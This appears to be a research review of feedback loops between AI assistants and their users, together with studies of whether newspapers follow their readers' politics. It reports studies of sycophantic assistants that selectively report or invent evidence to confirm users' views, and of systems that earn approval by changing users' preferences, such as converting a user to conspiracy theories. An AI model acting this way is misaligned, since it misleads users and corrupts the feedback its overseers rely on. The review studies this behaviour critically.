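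### What real users reward

Later evidence from real users makes the simulations more plausible, although it doesn't show the same training effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used another Claude model to find conversations that might distort users' picture of reality, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

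Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It was well below average when they showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values, perhaps because those signs often included regret. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can give it a low rating, but a person who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it, so the developer can't learn of the problem from their ratings.

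These conversations contain signs of changed beliefs, but Sharma and colleagues didn't survey users before and after them. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The comparison doesn't show whether training on these ratings would make the problem worse. The team did test one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts, and found that choosing its highest-scoring answers neither greatly increased nor reduced the behaviour.

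Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared ratings by users with ratings by paid workers. They measured how often the preferred answer was more validating than the alternative, minus how often it was less validating. The users came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, crowd workers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The Community Alignment ratings came from annotators in five countries and were collected to study differences in values.

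| Claims in the user's message | Chatbot Arena users | HH-RLHF crowd workers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Contested factual claims | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, Arena users favoured validation slightly less than the crowd workers. They favoured it much more when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, for instance insisting that a friend had no right to be upset about a broken promise. This partly fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that a bias due to shared belief should be strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts. However, the two groups rated different conversations with answers from different models, so the gap may not be due to Arena users rating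 replies to their own prompts.

Training on Arena votes could teach an assistant to endorse users' moral claims more often. The votes don't show which moral views the assistant would express.

### How companies use ratings in 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent description, explains how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences provided the main reward. The team also tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

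In the end, Nie and colleagues used only predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation, and only to help select answers for the model to imitate. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question. Their approach is more cautious than that of Han and colleagues, who gave hearts their own reward. Users' ratings still influence the model because they help determine which examples it learns from.

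Other companies' practices are less clear. Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, write that human feedback remains central to later training, but they discuss training on thumbs ratings only as a possible source of bad incentives. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra does not make clear whether users' ratings served as a reward. The company's 2025 promise to favour long-term satisfaction would not necessarily reduce flattery. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use, but training on them still made its assistant more cheerful and less helpful.

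User approval can also influence an assistant without entering its training, when companies try out new versions on users. A company that tries several versions and keeps the one users like best is applying best-of-N selection to whole models instead of single answers. Favourable trial results helped persuade OpenAI to launch the GPT-4o update.

Meta ran week-long trials of its character models, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how many people chatted and 19.4% on a measure of how much they chatted. The exception, version 12, barely changed how many people chatted and lowered how much they chatted by 2.9%. Meta's own reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, and the team concluded that it had trained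 too hard on those scores. The team now aims to keep this win rate below 65%. Engagement figures would not expose a model that people enjoyed because it agreed with them.

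## When does the two-way loop settle, and when does it run away?

If a shift in users' views comes back to them smaller after one trip around the loop, its effects fade and opinions settle, but if it comes back larger, the effects keep growing.

### A two-equation model

A small invented model makes this precise. Let a be the assistant's position on rent limits and u its users' average position, on an open-ended scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean more support. In each round, which might be one new version of the assistant, both positions change:

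new a = a + f(u − a) + s(d − a)

new u = u + h(a − u) + k(e − u)

The assistant closes a fraction f of its gap to the users (the assistant follows) and a fraction s of its gap to d, the position set by the developer's written standard. Users close a fraction h of their gap to the assistant (the assistant leads) and a fraction k of their gap to e, the position that outside influences such as news, friends and experience push them toward.

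If s and k are both zero, only the assistant and its users matter. They move toward each other at speeds in the ratio f to h, so the quantity h·a + f·u never changes. From starting positions a0 and u0, both therefore end at

(h·a0 + f·u0) / (f + h)

Suppose the assistant starts at 0 and the users at 1. If f is 0.30 and h is 0.01, both end at 0.97, so the users are the anchor. If f is 0.02 and h is 0.05, both end at 0.29, so the assistant is the anchor. An assistant that hardly persuades anyone could still be the anchor if it followed its users even less. The sum of the two rates affects only how fast the assistant and users converge. The gap between them halves in about two rounds in the first case and ten in the second.

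Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a richer version of this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages the views of the people they listen to with the output of an AI system. The system keeps retraining on a weighted average of everyone's views. As in the simple model, everybody ends at the same position, a weighted average of where people started. The researchers measure how far this consensus is from the plain average of the original information.

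People in the model belong to a majority or a minority, and mostly listen to their own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, it has 67% of the information. Even without AI, its weight in the consensus exceeds 67% and approaches 80% as the groups become more separate. Training that gives the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the consensus worse. Favouring the minority can help, but it can also overcorrect.

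Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when the system retrains faster than a certain speed, almost no choice of training weights improves the consensus at every level of separation and reliance on AI they consider, because the system keeps learning from views it has just shaped. In their model, no new information arrives after the start, so we can't tell from it whether later evidence would correct the consensus.

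### Adding outside influences

When s and k are above zero, the starting positions eventually stop mattering. The outcome depends on d and e, which are now the two parties' independent positions, and on two shares:

p = f / (f + s) and q = h / (h + k)

The assistant's position is a and the users' position is u. Users account for a share p of the total pull on the assistant, and a standard at d accounts for the rest. The assistant accounts for a share q of the total pull on users, and outside influences at e account for the rest. The assistant then settles at a = p·u + (1 − p)·d and the users at u = q·a + (1 − q)·e. If d = 0 (a neutral standard), e = 1, p = 0.75 and q = 0.2, the assistant settles at 0.71 and the users at 0.94. They never fully agree, because the standard keeps pulling the assistant toward 0 while outside influences keep pulling the users toward 1.

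Strong approval training can push a model well past its raters' average opinion, so suppose the assistant now aims at g times the users' position instead of at the position itself. If users then move by one point for some outside reason, the assistant eventually moves by p·g points, which moves the users by a further p·q·g. The next trip around the loop adds (p·q·g)², and so on. When p·q·g is below 1, these additions shrink and the users move by 1/(1 − p·q·g) points in total. The loop runs away only when p·q·g exceeds 1.

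| Case (d = 0, e = 1) | p | q | g | Assistant settles at | Users settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant mostly follows users | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Stronger written standard | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Users rely heavily on the assistant | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Assistant exaggerates users' views | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Exaggeration with weak outside pulls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Never settles | Never settles |

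When users rely heavily on the assistant, the developer's standard mostly determines where both settle, even though the assistant follows users as closely as in the top row. With exaggeration, both can settle beyond either independent position without running away. At p = 0.75 and q = 0.2, the loop would run away only if g exceeded 6.7. A loop can also amplify a great deal and still settle. If p·q·g is 0.9, every outside push on users ends up ten times as large.

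The model can also be used to compare a shared slant with mirroring. Suppose outside influences put half the users at +1 and half at −1, with p = 0.75, q = 0.2 and a neutral standard. A single assistant that follows the average stays at 0 and draws the two groups to +0.80 and −0.80. If each group has an assistant that follows only that group, the groups settle at +0.94 and −0.94, slightly closer together than with no assistant. With g at 1.5, they settle at +1.03 and −1.03. In this model, mirroring increases polarisation only if the assistant becomes more extreme than the user it mirrors.

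The rates can change, because people might stop using an assistant whose values are far from their own, which would weaken its influence. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the chance that someone uses an assistant falls with the squared distance between its values and theirs, but sycophancy hides part of that distance. If an honest assistant would keep 37% of its use, a sycophantic one at the same distance that hid 90% of the squared distance would keep about 90%.

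### Why runaway opinions stop somewhere

Real opinions can't grow without limit, since at most 100% of users can favour rent limits. Suppose outside influences alone would leave users evenly split, and the starting model argues for each side half the time. The developer retrains from that same model each round, at an optimisation strength of 5. The share of users in favour is then a weighted average of how often the assistant argues for rent limits (30%) and the even split (70%).

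When users are almost evenly split, training multiplies the majority's small lead by about five, and users take up 30% of the result, so the lead grows by half each time around the loop. It stops growing when about 63% of users favour rent limits and the assistant argues for them 94% of the time. Neither the users nor the assistant anchors the outcome, because each would have been at 50% without the other. A small accident at the start decides which side wins, so if opponents of rent limits had been slightly ahead, they would have ended with the 63%.

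*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) finds a similar threshold for one person using a sycophantic assistant. When the feedback is strong enough, the person can settle on a false belief that is hard to leave. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) add other people to this kind of model. In their simulations, a few well-informed people with many contacts could pull a whole network out of the false belief. The researchers assumed that these people would keep moving toward the truth whatever anyone else believed.

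### Counting the same evidence twice

The two-equation model does not include how confident people are in their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues include confidence in the formal model behind their lock-in hypothesis, and find that a loop can make a false belief permanent even while people keep collecting good evidence.

In this model, one assistant and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the effect of rent limits on house building. In each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement, then tells the assistant their overall estimate and how precise they think it is. The assistant combines these reports and sends the result to everyone, and each person combines it with their own measurements. People don't talk to each other.

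The assistant multiplies the precision each person reports by a trust factor, λ1, and people multiply the precision the assistant reports by another, λ2. A factor of 1 means taking the stated precision at face value, and 0.1 means treating the report as a tenth as precise as stated.

The error arises because people treat the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own. For example, suppose a person and an assistant trust each other fully, and the person makes a single measurement and reports it. When the assistant repeats it back, the person counts it as a second measurement. The person then reports two measurements' worth of evidence, hears that back, adds the original and has three, even though only one measurement was made.

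With more people, each trip around the loop multiplies the returning evidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2. At 0.9, one measurement ends up with ten times its proper weight. People become overconfident, but new measurements can still correct them. Above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. The estimate then stops moving, close to the value the early measurements gave. Qiu and colleagues prove that estimates converge to the truth with probability 1 when (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is higher. At 1.1, all 15 of their numerical runs settled on a wrong value.

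The threshold looks easy to cross. With 100 people and an assistant (N = 101), trust only has to exceed 0.1 in both directions. The result also holds when trust varies between people and changes slowly over time, as long as the total stays far enough above the threshold.

However, the permanent error the theorem guarantees may be small. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements alone is typically ten times as accurate as one person's measurement. Freezing near that average might do little harm. It would matter much more if people had started with the same mistake and later evidence would have exposed it.

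Trust may also shrink as groups grow. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the assistant divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, adding users no longer brings the loop closer to the threshold. Approval training seems closer to this case, because in the Bradley-Terry formula a 60% preference gives the same score gap whether a hundred or a million people gave ratings. If the assistant gave all its users together the weight of one fully trusted source, the loop would run away only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves.

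Independent evidence can also enter from outside the loop. People in the model keep measuring, but they never check the assistant's answer against a source it hasn't influenced. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data as forces that work against lock-in. How these forces interact with the loop is an open question.

### A simulation with 100 artificial users

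Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 users and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included population decline and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the authority read users' opinions and gave its own, and the users then updated theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

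On all four topics, opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 after 200 rounds. On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two groups averaging about 0.5 and finished around 0.9. The researchers found the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They told users that the authority was an expert, banned them from calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance in under ten words. The simulation introduced no new evidence about the topics. The same model also played every part, so its slant may have been the anchor. To test this, the researchers could have used one model for the users and a model with a different slant for the authority. They also looked for shrinking diversity in real ChatGPT conversations, which is a separate kind of evidence.

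### One user and an agreeable assistant

A runaway loop can develop with just one user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a single user who reasons perfectly from their beliefs about the assistant. They wanted to explain why some people became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. A support group had documented almost 300 such cases.

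The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view, choosing it with the probability that they currently give it. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The assistant reports one piece. Usually it picks at random and reports it honestly, but with probability π it gives whichever report best supports the user's stated view, and may make it up.
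4. The user updates by the rules of probability, assuming that the report was impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false claim. Each report changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so reaching that certainty takes 12 more false-leaning reports than true-leaning ones. With an impartial assistant, the chance of this happening is below 1%. Spirals were significantly more common than that even when π was 0.1, and half of the users spiralled when π was 1. At π = 1 the assistant only echoed the user, so chance early in the conversation determined which belief the user ended up with.

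False information alone didn't explain the result, because an assistant that made up random reports at the same rate caused fewer spirals whenever that rate was above zero. Its errors didn't depend on what the user had just said, so expressing a wrong belief didn't bring the user more support for it.

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the assistant to true evidence but let it choose which of two pieces to report. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. A piece picked at random supports the false view 40% of the time, but at least one of the two supports it 64% of the time. When the user states the false view, a sycophantic assistant can therefore support it in most rounds without lying. With five pieces to choose from, it could do so 92% of the time, and a real assistant usually has many more facts available.

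An experiment with people supports this part of the model. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Ordinary GPT-5.1 tended to offer examples that fitted a participant's guess. Among its users, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among participants who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The puzzle had low stakes, and people may defend political views more stubbornly than guesses about numbers.

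Chandra and colleagues also tested the effect of warning the user that the assistant may be sycophantic. The warned user estimates how often it is sycophantic while also judging the claim. The warning reduced the rate of spirals to roughly 1.5% or less. Some risk is unavoidable, because even a perfect reasoner who is 99% sure can expect to be wrong about one time in a hundred. But spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became rarer from 0.6 upward, because constant agreement was easy to detect.

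When the user had been warned, an assistant limited to true evidence caused spirals more often than one that made things up, probably because selective facts look more like honest reporting. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases in spiraling matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

The model is better at showing that a spiral is possible than at predicting how many people will have one. It reduces belief to one yes-or-no question and gives the user no other source of information. The researchers suggest that π is between 0.5 and 0.7 for leading assistants, based on a study of how often models gave in to users. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that models in that study switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

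The assistant in these simulations also never learns from its user, because π is fixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Paul Gallacher in which sycophancy instead increases when users are satisfied. This two-way influence makes spirals develop faster.

### Changing the rater instead of the answer

In all these models, the assistant influences users only as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why training can reward the influence itself, as it did in the risky-choice simulation by Williams and colleagues. If people's preferences can change, a system can earn more approval either by giving better answers or by changing its users so that they approve more easily.

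Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. A system that converts him loses 100 points in the first round, breaks even in the second and is ahead from the third. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three rounds ahead, its best policy is therefore to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for preferences that can shift once and never shift back. If a higher average rating is achievable after the shift than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the shift.

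Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep him that way, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Collecting new ratings might not help, because once converted, Bob would ask for more conspiracy content.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard approval training to judging everything by a person's final preferences, because raters give their verdict after reading the answer. Judging this way gives the system more freedom to influence people, since their original objections never count. The comparison can also help explain sycophancy, because flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts can change raters' minds before they rate the answer.

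Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives. If winning someone over takes ten conversations, training that scores each conversation separately can't directly reward it. But short-term training can encourage clickbait, which gets clicks but later reduces users' trust. A system that planned further ahead would have a reason to avoid it.

The researchers compare eight possible objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. For example, one allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing. Developers also can't identify bad influence from the ratings alone, because a pupil who hates the first music lesson and loves the later ones could have the same ratings as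 Bob.

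## Do newspapers follow their readers?

Local newspapers in the United States tend to share their readers' political leanings. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), the best-known study of the subject, compared the wording of more than 400 daily newspapers with the politics of the places where they sold. It concluded that newspapers mostly follow their readers, whose politics explained far more of the differences in slant than owners did. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but the study leaves open how much newspapers also influence their readers' politics.

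### Why an outlet might follow

Readers may simply enjoy news that agrees with them. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) builds a model around this taste. To illustrate slant, it imagines two reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper prints the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and shows a queue for unemployment benefits. The other prints "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist. Neither story contains a false statement, but the first leaves out the earlier rate and the second leaves out the current one.

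In the model, readers enjoy a report less the further it is from what they believe. They also dislike slant itself, because working out the truth from slanted news takes effort. Both losses grow with the square of the distance. A newspaper with no competitor then earns the most by printing a weighted average:

report = w × readers' belief + (1 − w) × facts

The weight w on readers' belief is the strength of their taste for agreement divided by the combined strength of that taste and their dislike of slant. If readers' belief is at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the facts point to 4, the newspaper reports 6 when the two are equally strong, and 7 when the taste for agreement is three times as strong as the dislike of slant. Readers' beliefs never change in this model, so newspapers can only follow them.

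Competition doesn't reduce slant when all readers share a belief. Two newspapers would both print the report at 6 and compete only on price. When readers disagree, a single newspaper aims for the middle, as long as their beliefs aren't too far apart. Two competing newspapers move apart, because newspapers that differ more can charge more. With readers spread evenly between −1 and +1, they slant toward −1.5 and +1.5, beyond their most extreme readers. Slant is therefore only a rough guide to what an outlet's readers think. Someone who read both newspapers could recover the facts that each left out.

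Gentzkow and Shapiro proposed a different motive in an earlier paper, *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want accurate news but don't know which newspapers are reliable, so they judge quality partly by whether a report fits what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of a claim, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). The reader should raise the chance that the newspaper is excellent from 50% to 59% if it confirms the claim, and lower it to 31% if it contradicts the claim. A mediocre newspaper can therefore improve its reputation by telling readers what they expect to hear, even though they would prefer the truth.

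If readers are judging quality, slant should be weaker on subjects where readers soon find out what happened, because a wrong report then hurts the newspaper. The 2006 model also predicts that competition can reduce slant. If readers just enjoy agreement, neither finding out the truth nor competition reliably reduces slant. Raters who favour an assistant's agreeable answers could have either motive.

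### Measuring slant with politicians' phrases

To test whether newspapers follow their readers, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant using phrases that American politicians choose for political effect, so that the measure didn't rely on anyone's impression of a newspaper. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on a dead person's assets the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A senior Republican staff member explained that "estate tax" sounds as if it affects only the wealthy, while "death tax" sounds as if it affects everyone.

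Newspapers differ in the same way. The Washington Post, which has a more liberal reputation than the Washington Times, used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". For the Times, the ratio was 1.3. In slides about the study, Gentzkow and Shapiro give another example from a debate over letting workers invest part of their Social Security (state pension) contributions. In Congress, Democrats said "private account" 542 times and Republicans said it 5 times, while Republicans said "personal account" 184 times and Democrats said it 48 times. On 23 June 2005, a Post headline about a Republican plan used "private accounts" and a Times headline used "personal accounts".

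The researchers built their index in four steps:

1. They counted the two-word and three-word phrases that each member of Congress used in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official record of debates.
2. They discarded phrases that were very rare or very common in newspapers, then kept the 500 of each length that best distinguished the parties.
3. For each phrase, they estimated how its use changed with the share of a member's constituents who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004.
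4. They counted the same 1,000 phrases in each newspaper's 2005 news coverage and calculated which Bush vote best matched its wording.

The calculation in the last step is

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

where the sums run over all 1,000 phrases. For each phrase, f is its share of the newspaper's uses of the 1,000 phrases, a is the share expected from a politician whose district had no Bush voters, and b is how much that share rises as the Bush vote goes from 0% to 100%. Phrases that both parties use equally have a b near zero and hardly count. A slant of 0.47 means that the newspaper uses these phrases like a politician from a district where 47% voted for Bush. The index can rank newspapers from left to right, but it can't identify which of them is unbiased.

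Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated it for 433 newspapers, which together had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They excluded Associated Press stories and, as far as the databases allowed, opinion pieces. In a manual check of seven phrases, 71% of uses were in the newspapers' own news stories and 22% were in definite or possible opinion pieces. The main analysis covered 429 newspapers, because four, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, had no clear local market.

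The index contains a lot of noise. Among members of Congress, it had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bush vote in their constituencies, so political position accounted for about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in scores. If the same is true of newspapers, the other 63% is noise. The index had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings by users of Mondo Times, a website that lists news outlets.

Some phrases also reflect a newspaper's subject matter more than its slant. The researchers dropped the Chicago Defender because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, or more than 13 times the typical distance. Much of that gap came from a single phrase, "African American", which Democrats in Congress used far more than Republicans.

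### Do readers prefer newspapers that agree with them?

Following only pays if readers prefer like-minded news. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that a household's satisfaction with a newspaper is

general appeal − γ × (slant − ideal slant)² + the household's own taste

The number γ sets how much a political mismatch lowers a household's satisfaction. The formula squares the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the loss. A household's ideal slant depends on how Republican its zip code (postal area) is. The household reads the newspaper if its satisfaction is above zero.

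To test this, the researchers compared zip codes within a single market, usually a metropolitan area. Comparing cities would be a poor test, because a newspaper might sell well in a Republican city for its sports pages, and it might have chosen its slant to suit the city. Suppose a right-leaning newspaper sells to 30% of households in its city's most Republican zip codes and 20% in the most Democratic ones, while a left-leaning newspaper in another city shows the reverse. Neither newspaper is more popular overall, so the difference must come from how well each suits particular neighbourhoods.

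The data covered 290 newspapers and 16,043 combinations of newspaper and zip code. Election results weren't available by zip code, so the researchers used the share of political donations that went to Republicans. They also adjusted for factors such as income, race and education. Right-leaning newspapers did relatively better in Republican zip codes, and left-leaning newspapers in Democratic ones.

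By their preferred estimate, if a newspaper moves one standard deviation to the right (0.04 on the index), the odds that a household reads it rise by about half in a zip code where 70% of donations go to Republicans, relative to one in the same market where 30% do. This estimate corrects for noise in the index by using the overall vote in a newspaper's home market to predict its slant. The correction made the effect 2.6 times as large, close to the 2.7 times expected if 63% of measured slant were noise.

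### The slant that would sell the most copies

With these estimates, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the slant that would sell the most copies of each newspaper. They assume that every copy earns the same profit, so this is also the profit-maximising slant. For the average newspaper it was 0.460, and the actual slant was 0.473. The gap is statistically detectable but only about a third of a standard deviation. If journalists or national politicians were pulling the whole industry to one side, the gap should be larger. Researchers could make the same comparison for assistants by testing whether they express the opinions that would win the most approval from their users.

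A newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from its best slant would lose about 18% of its circulation, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 38%. This estimate changed a great deal as the study developed. *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an early draft, reports a loss of some 3% for a small departure. Readers evidently prefer like-minded newspapers, but it is much less clear how much a newspaper would lose by ignoring them.

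The estimates of what readers want are also open to reverse causality. A conservative newspaper might sell well in one part of a city, perhaps because delivery is better there, and gradually make people there more Republican. If they then donate more to Republicans, the data will seem to show that Republicans sought out the newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that they have no instrument to rule this out within a market. If it happens often, they have overestimated how much readers prefer newspapers that agree with them, and their estimate of the profit-maximising slant may be wrong too.

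### Testing for reverse causality between cities

The researchers had a better test for differences between markets. Where the Republican share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, newspapers' slant was 0.015 higher, or more than a third of a standard deviation.

To test for reverse causality, in which newspapers shape their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance as an instrument for local politics. Survey data from 1972 to 1998 recorded how many people in each market went to church at least monthly. Churchgoing areas vote more Republican, and a newspaper's slant probably has little effect on church attendance. The instrument limits the comparison to voting differences that church attendance predicts, leaving out any that newspapers might have caused.

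| | Ordinary comparison | With church attendance as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in slant as the Republican vote goes from 0% to 100% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Standard error (a measure of imprecision) | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.28 |

If much of the original relationship came from newspapers changing their readers, the instrument should have reduced the estimate. Instead, the estimate barely changed and, if anything, rose. This supports the view that newspapers follow their readers, but the standard error is larger, so the true effect could be anywhere from about a quarter of the original estimate to nearly double it.

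Church attendance might also affect the index independently of party politics. "Embryonic stem cell" was one of the most Republican phrases in Congress. A newspaper with many churchgoing readers might report on stem cell research because they care about it, regardless of how they vote. The newspaper would still be following its readers, but in its choice of topics. The index would record this as a move to the right.

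Even a precise match between the two estimates would not show that newspapers have little influence. The two-equation model of an assistant and its users can also describe a newspaper and its readers, with the editors' own views in place of the developer's standard. Suppose readers account for half of the total pull on the newspaper (p = 0.5), the newspaper accounts for a fifth of the total pull on readers (q = 0.2), and editors' views are unrelated to the outside influences on readers but vary as much from town to town. An ordinary comparison of towns would then give an estimate of 0.57 points of slant for each point of reader opinion, while a perfect instrument would give the true figure of 0.50. Church attendance is far too imprecise an instrument to detect a gap of that size.

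Newspapers could therefore influence their readers a fair amount without changing this result. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that newspapers affect beliefs, and cite evidence of this as a reason for their study. But they claim that this influence explains only a small part of the political differences between places, and that the differences come mostly from things like religion, race and geography.

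### Readers, owners and journalists

Within a state, differences in readers' politics explained about 22% of the variation in measured slant, and differences between owners explained about 4%. The owners' share is statistically indistinguishable from zero but could be as high as 13%. Newspapers with the same owner tend to have similar slants, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation falls to 0.09 after adjusting for the local vote and the state, because owners often buy newspapers in similar places. Political donations by newspaper companies and their executives had no clear relationship with slant either.

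Newspapers could also falsely appear to follow their readers if owners bought papers in towns that already shared the owners' politics. The researchers checked this by comparing newspapers owned by the same company. The relationship between readers' politics and slant was about as strong as before, at 0.160.

The 22% figure understates the role of readers' politics, the main influence on slant, because some of the variation in the index is noise that nothing can explain. If only 37% of the variation is real, readers' politics explains about 60% of the real part (22/37) and owners explain about 10%. These estimates are rough because nobody knows whether the index is as noisy for newspapers within a state as it is for politicians.

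Later studies of newspapers and television stations that changed owners attribute more influence to them. Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves warn that an owner may affect coverage of a particular subject without changing a newspaper's overall slant. They cite a study by Gilens and Hertzman, which found that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it.

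The influence of journalists is harder to separate from that of readers. A newspaper that hires local people who share the town's politics may lean the same way as its readers without trying to please them. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that a newspaper would not tolerate a mismatch with its readers for long. They estimate that reporters and editors cost about 10% of a typical newspaper's variable profit, while a mismatch of one standard deviation costs 18%. Replacing the staff would therefore be worthwhile unless equally good journalists with suitable views cost 180% more. This argument depends heavily on the 18% figure, which is uncertain. If the loss were 3%, as in the early draft, a premium of just over 30% would make replacement unprofitable.

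They also looked at stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus, whose reporters usually live far from their readers. The slant of these stories was related to readers' politics about as strongly as each newspaper's overall slant was. Many newspapers have no such bureau, so the test is fairly weak, but it suggests that the match isn't only due to local hiring. The researchers suggest that newspapers arrive at their slant through choices of staff, topics and house style, but they have no direct evidence for this.

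Leung and Strumpf (2024), in *Disentangling Demand and Supply of Media Bias*, found signs that editors sometimes slant the news more than readers' interest would explain. They studied the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, both of which Gentzkow and Shapiro had excluded from their main analysis. They recorded which articles were on each newspaper's homepage, measured each article's popularity from Twitter posts, and estimated political slant with a model trained on tweets by about 2,100 politicians.

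Popular articles stayed on the homepage longer, as they would if newspapers followed their readers. But among equally popular articles at the New York Times, the more liberal ones stayed longer. At the Wall Street Journal there was generally no clear difference, although conservative articles stayed longer in some categories, such as US news. Leung and Strumpf attribute these differences to the newspapers' own preferences.

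Twitter is an imperfect measure of what readers want, however. Subscribers may enjoy liberal articles without posting about them, and editors who know this could be following their readers after all. An article's popularity is also partly a result of the editors' choices. Leung and Strumpf estimate that being on the homepage increases an article's tweets by 35% for the New York Times and 162% for the Wall Street Journal.

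### Does slant change when readers change?

Most of Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence comes from a single year. A newspaper that matched its town in 2005 might have adapted to it recently, or might have kept a slant that its founders chose to suit the town long before. They also compared the same newspapers in 2000 and 2004, using a preliminary version of the index, and found that slant changed along with the local vote. This comparison removes permanent differences between towns, but a newspaper that moved to the right could have caused its readers to move too.

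Slant can change over longer periods. Hirano and Snyder, in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, found that newspapers were highly partisan at first and gradually became less so, changing as much after the 1910s as before. Changes in readers, owners or the newspaper business could all have contributed.

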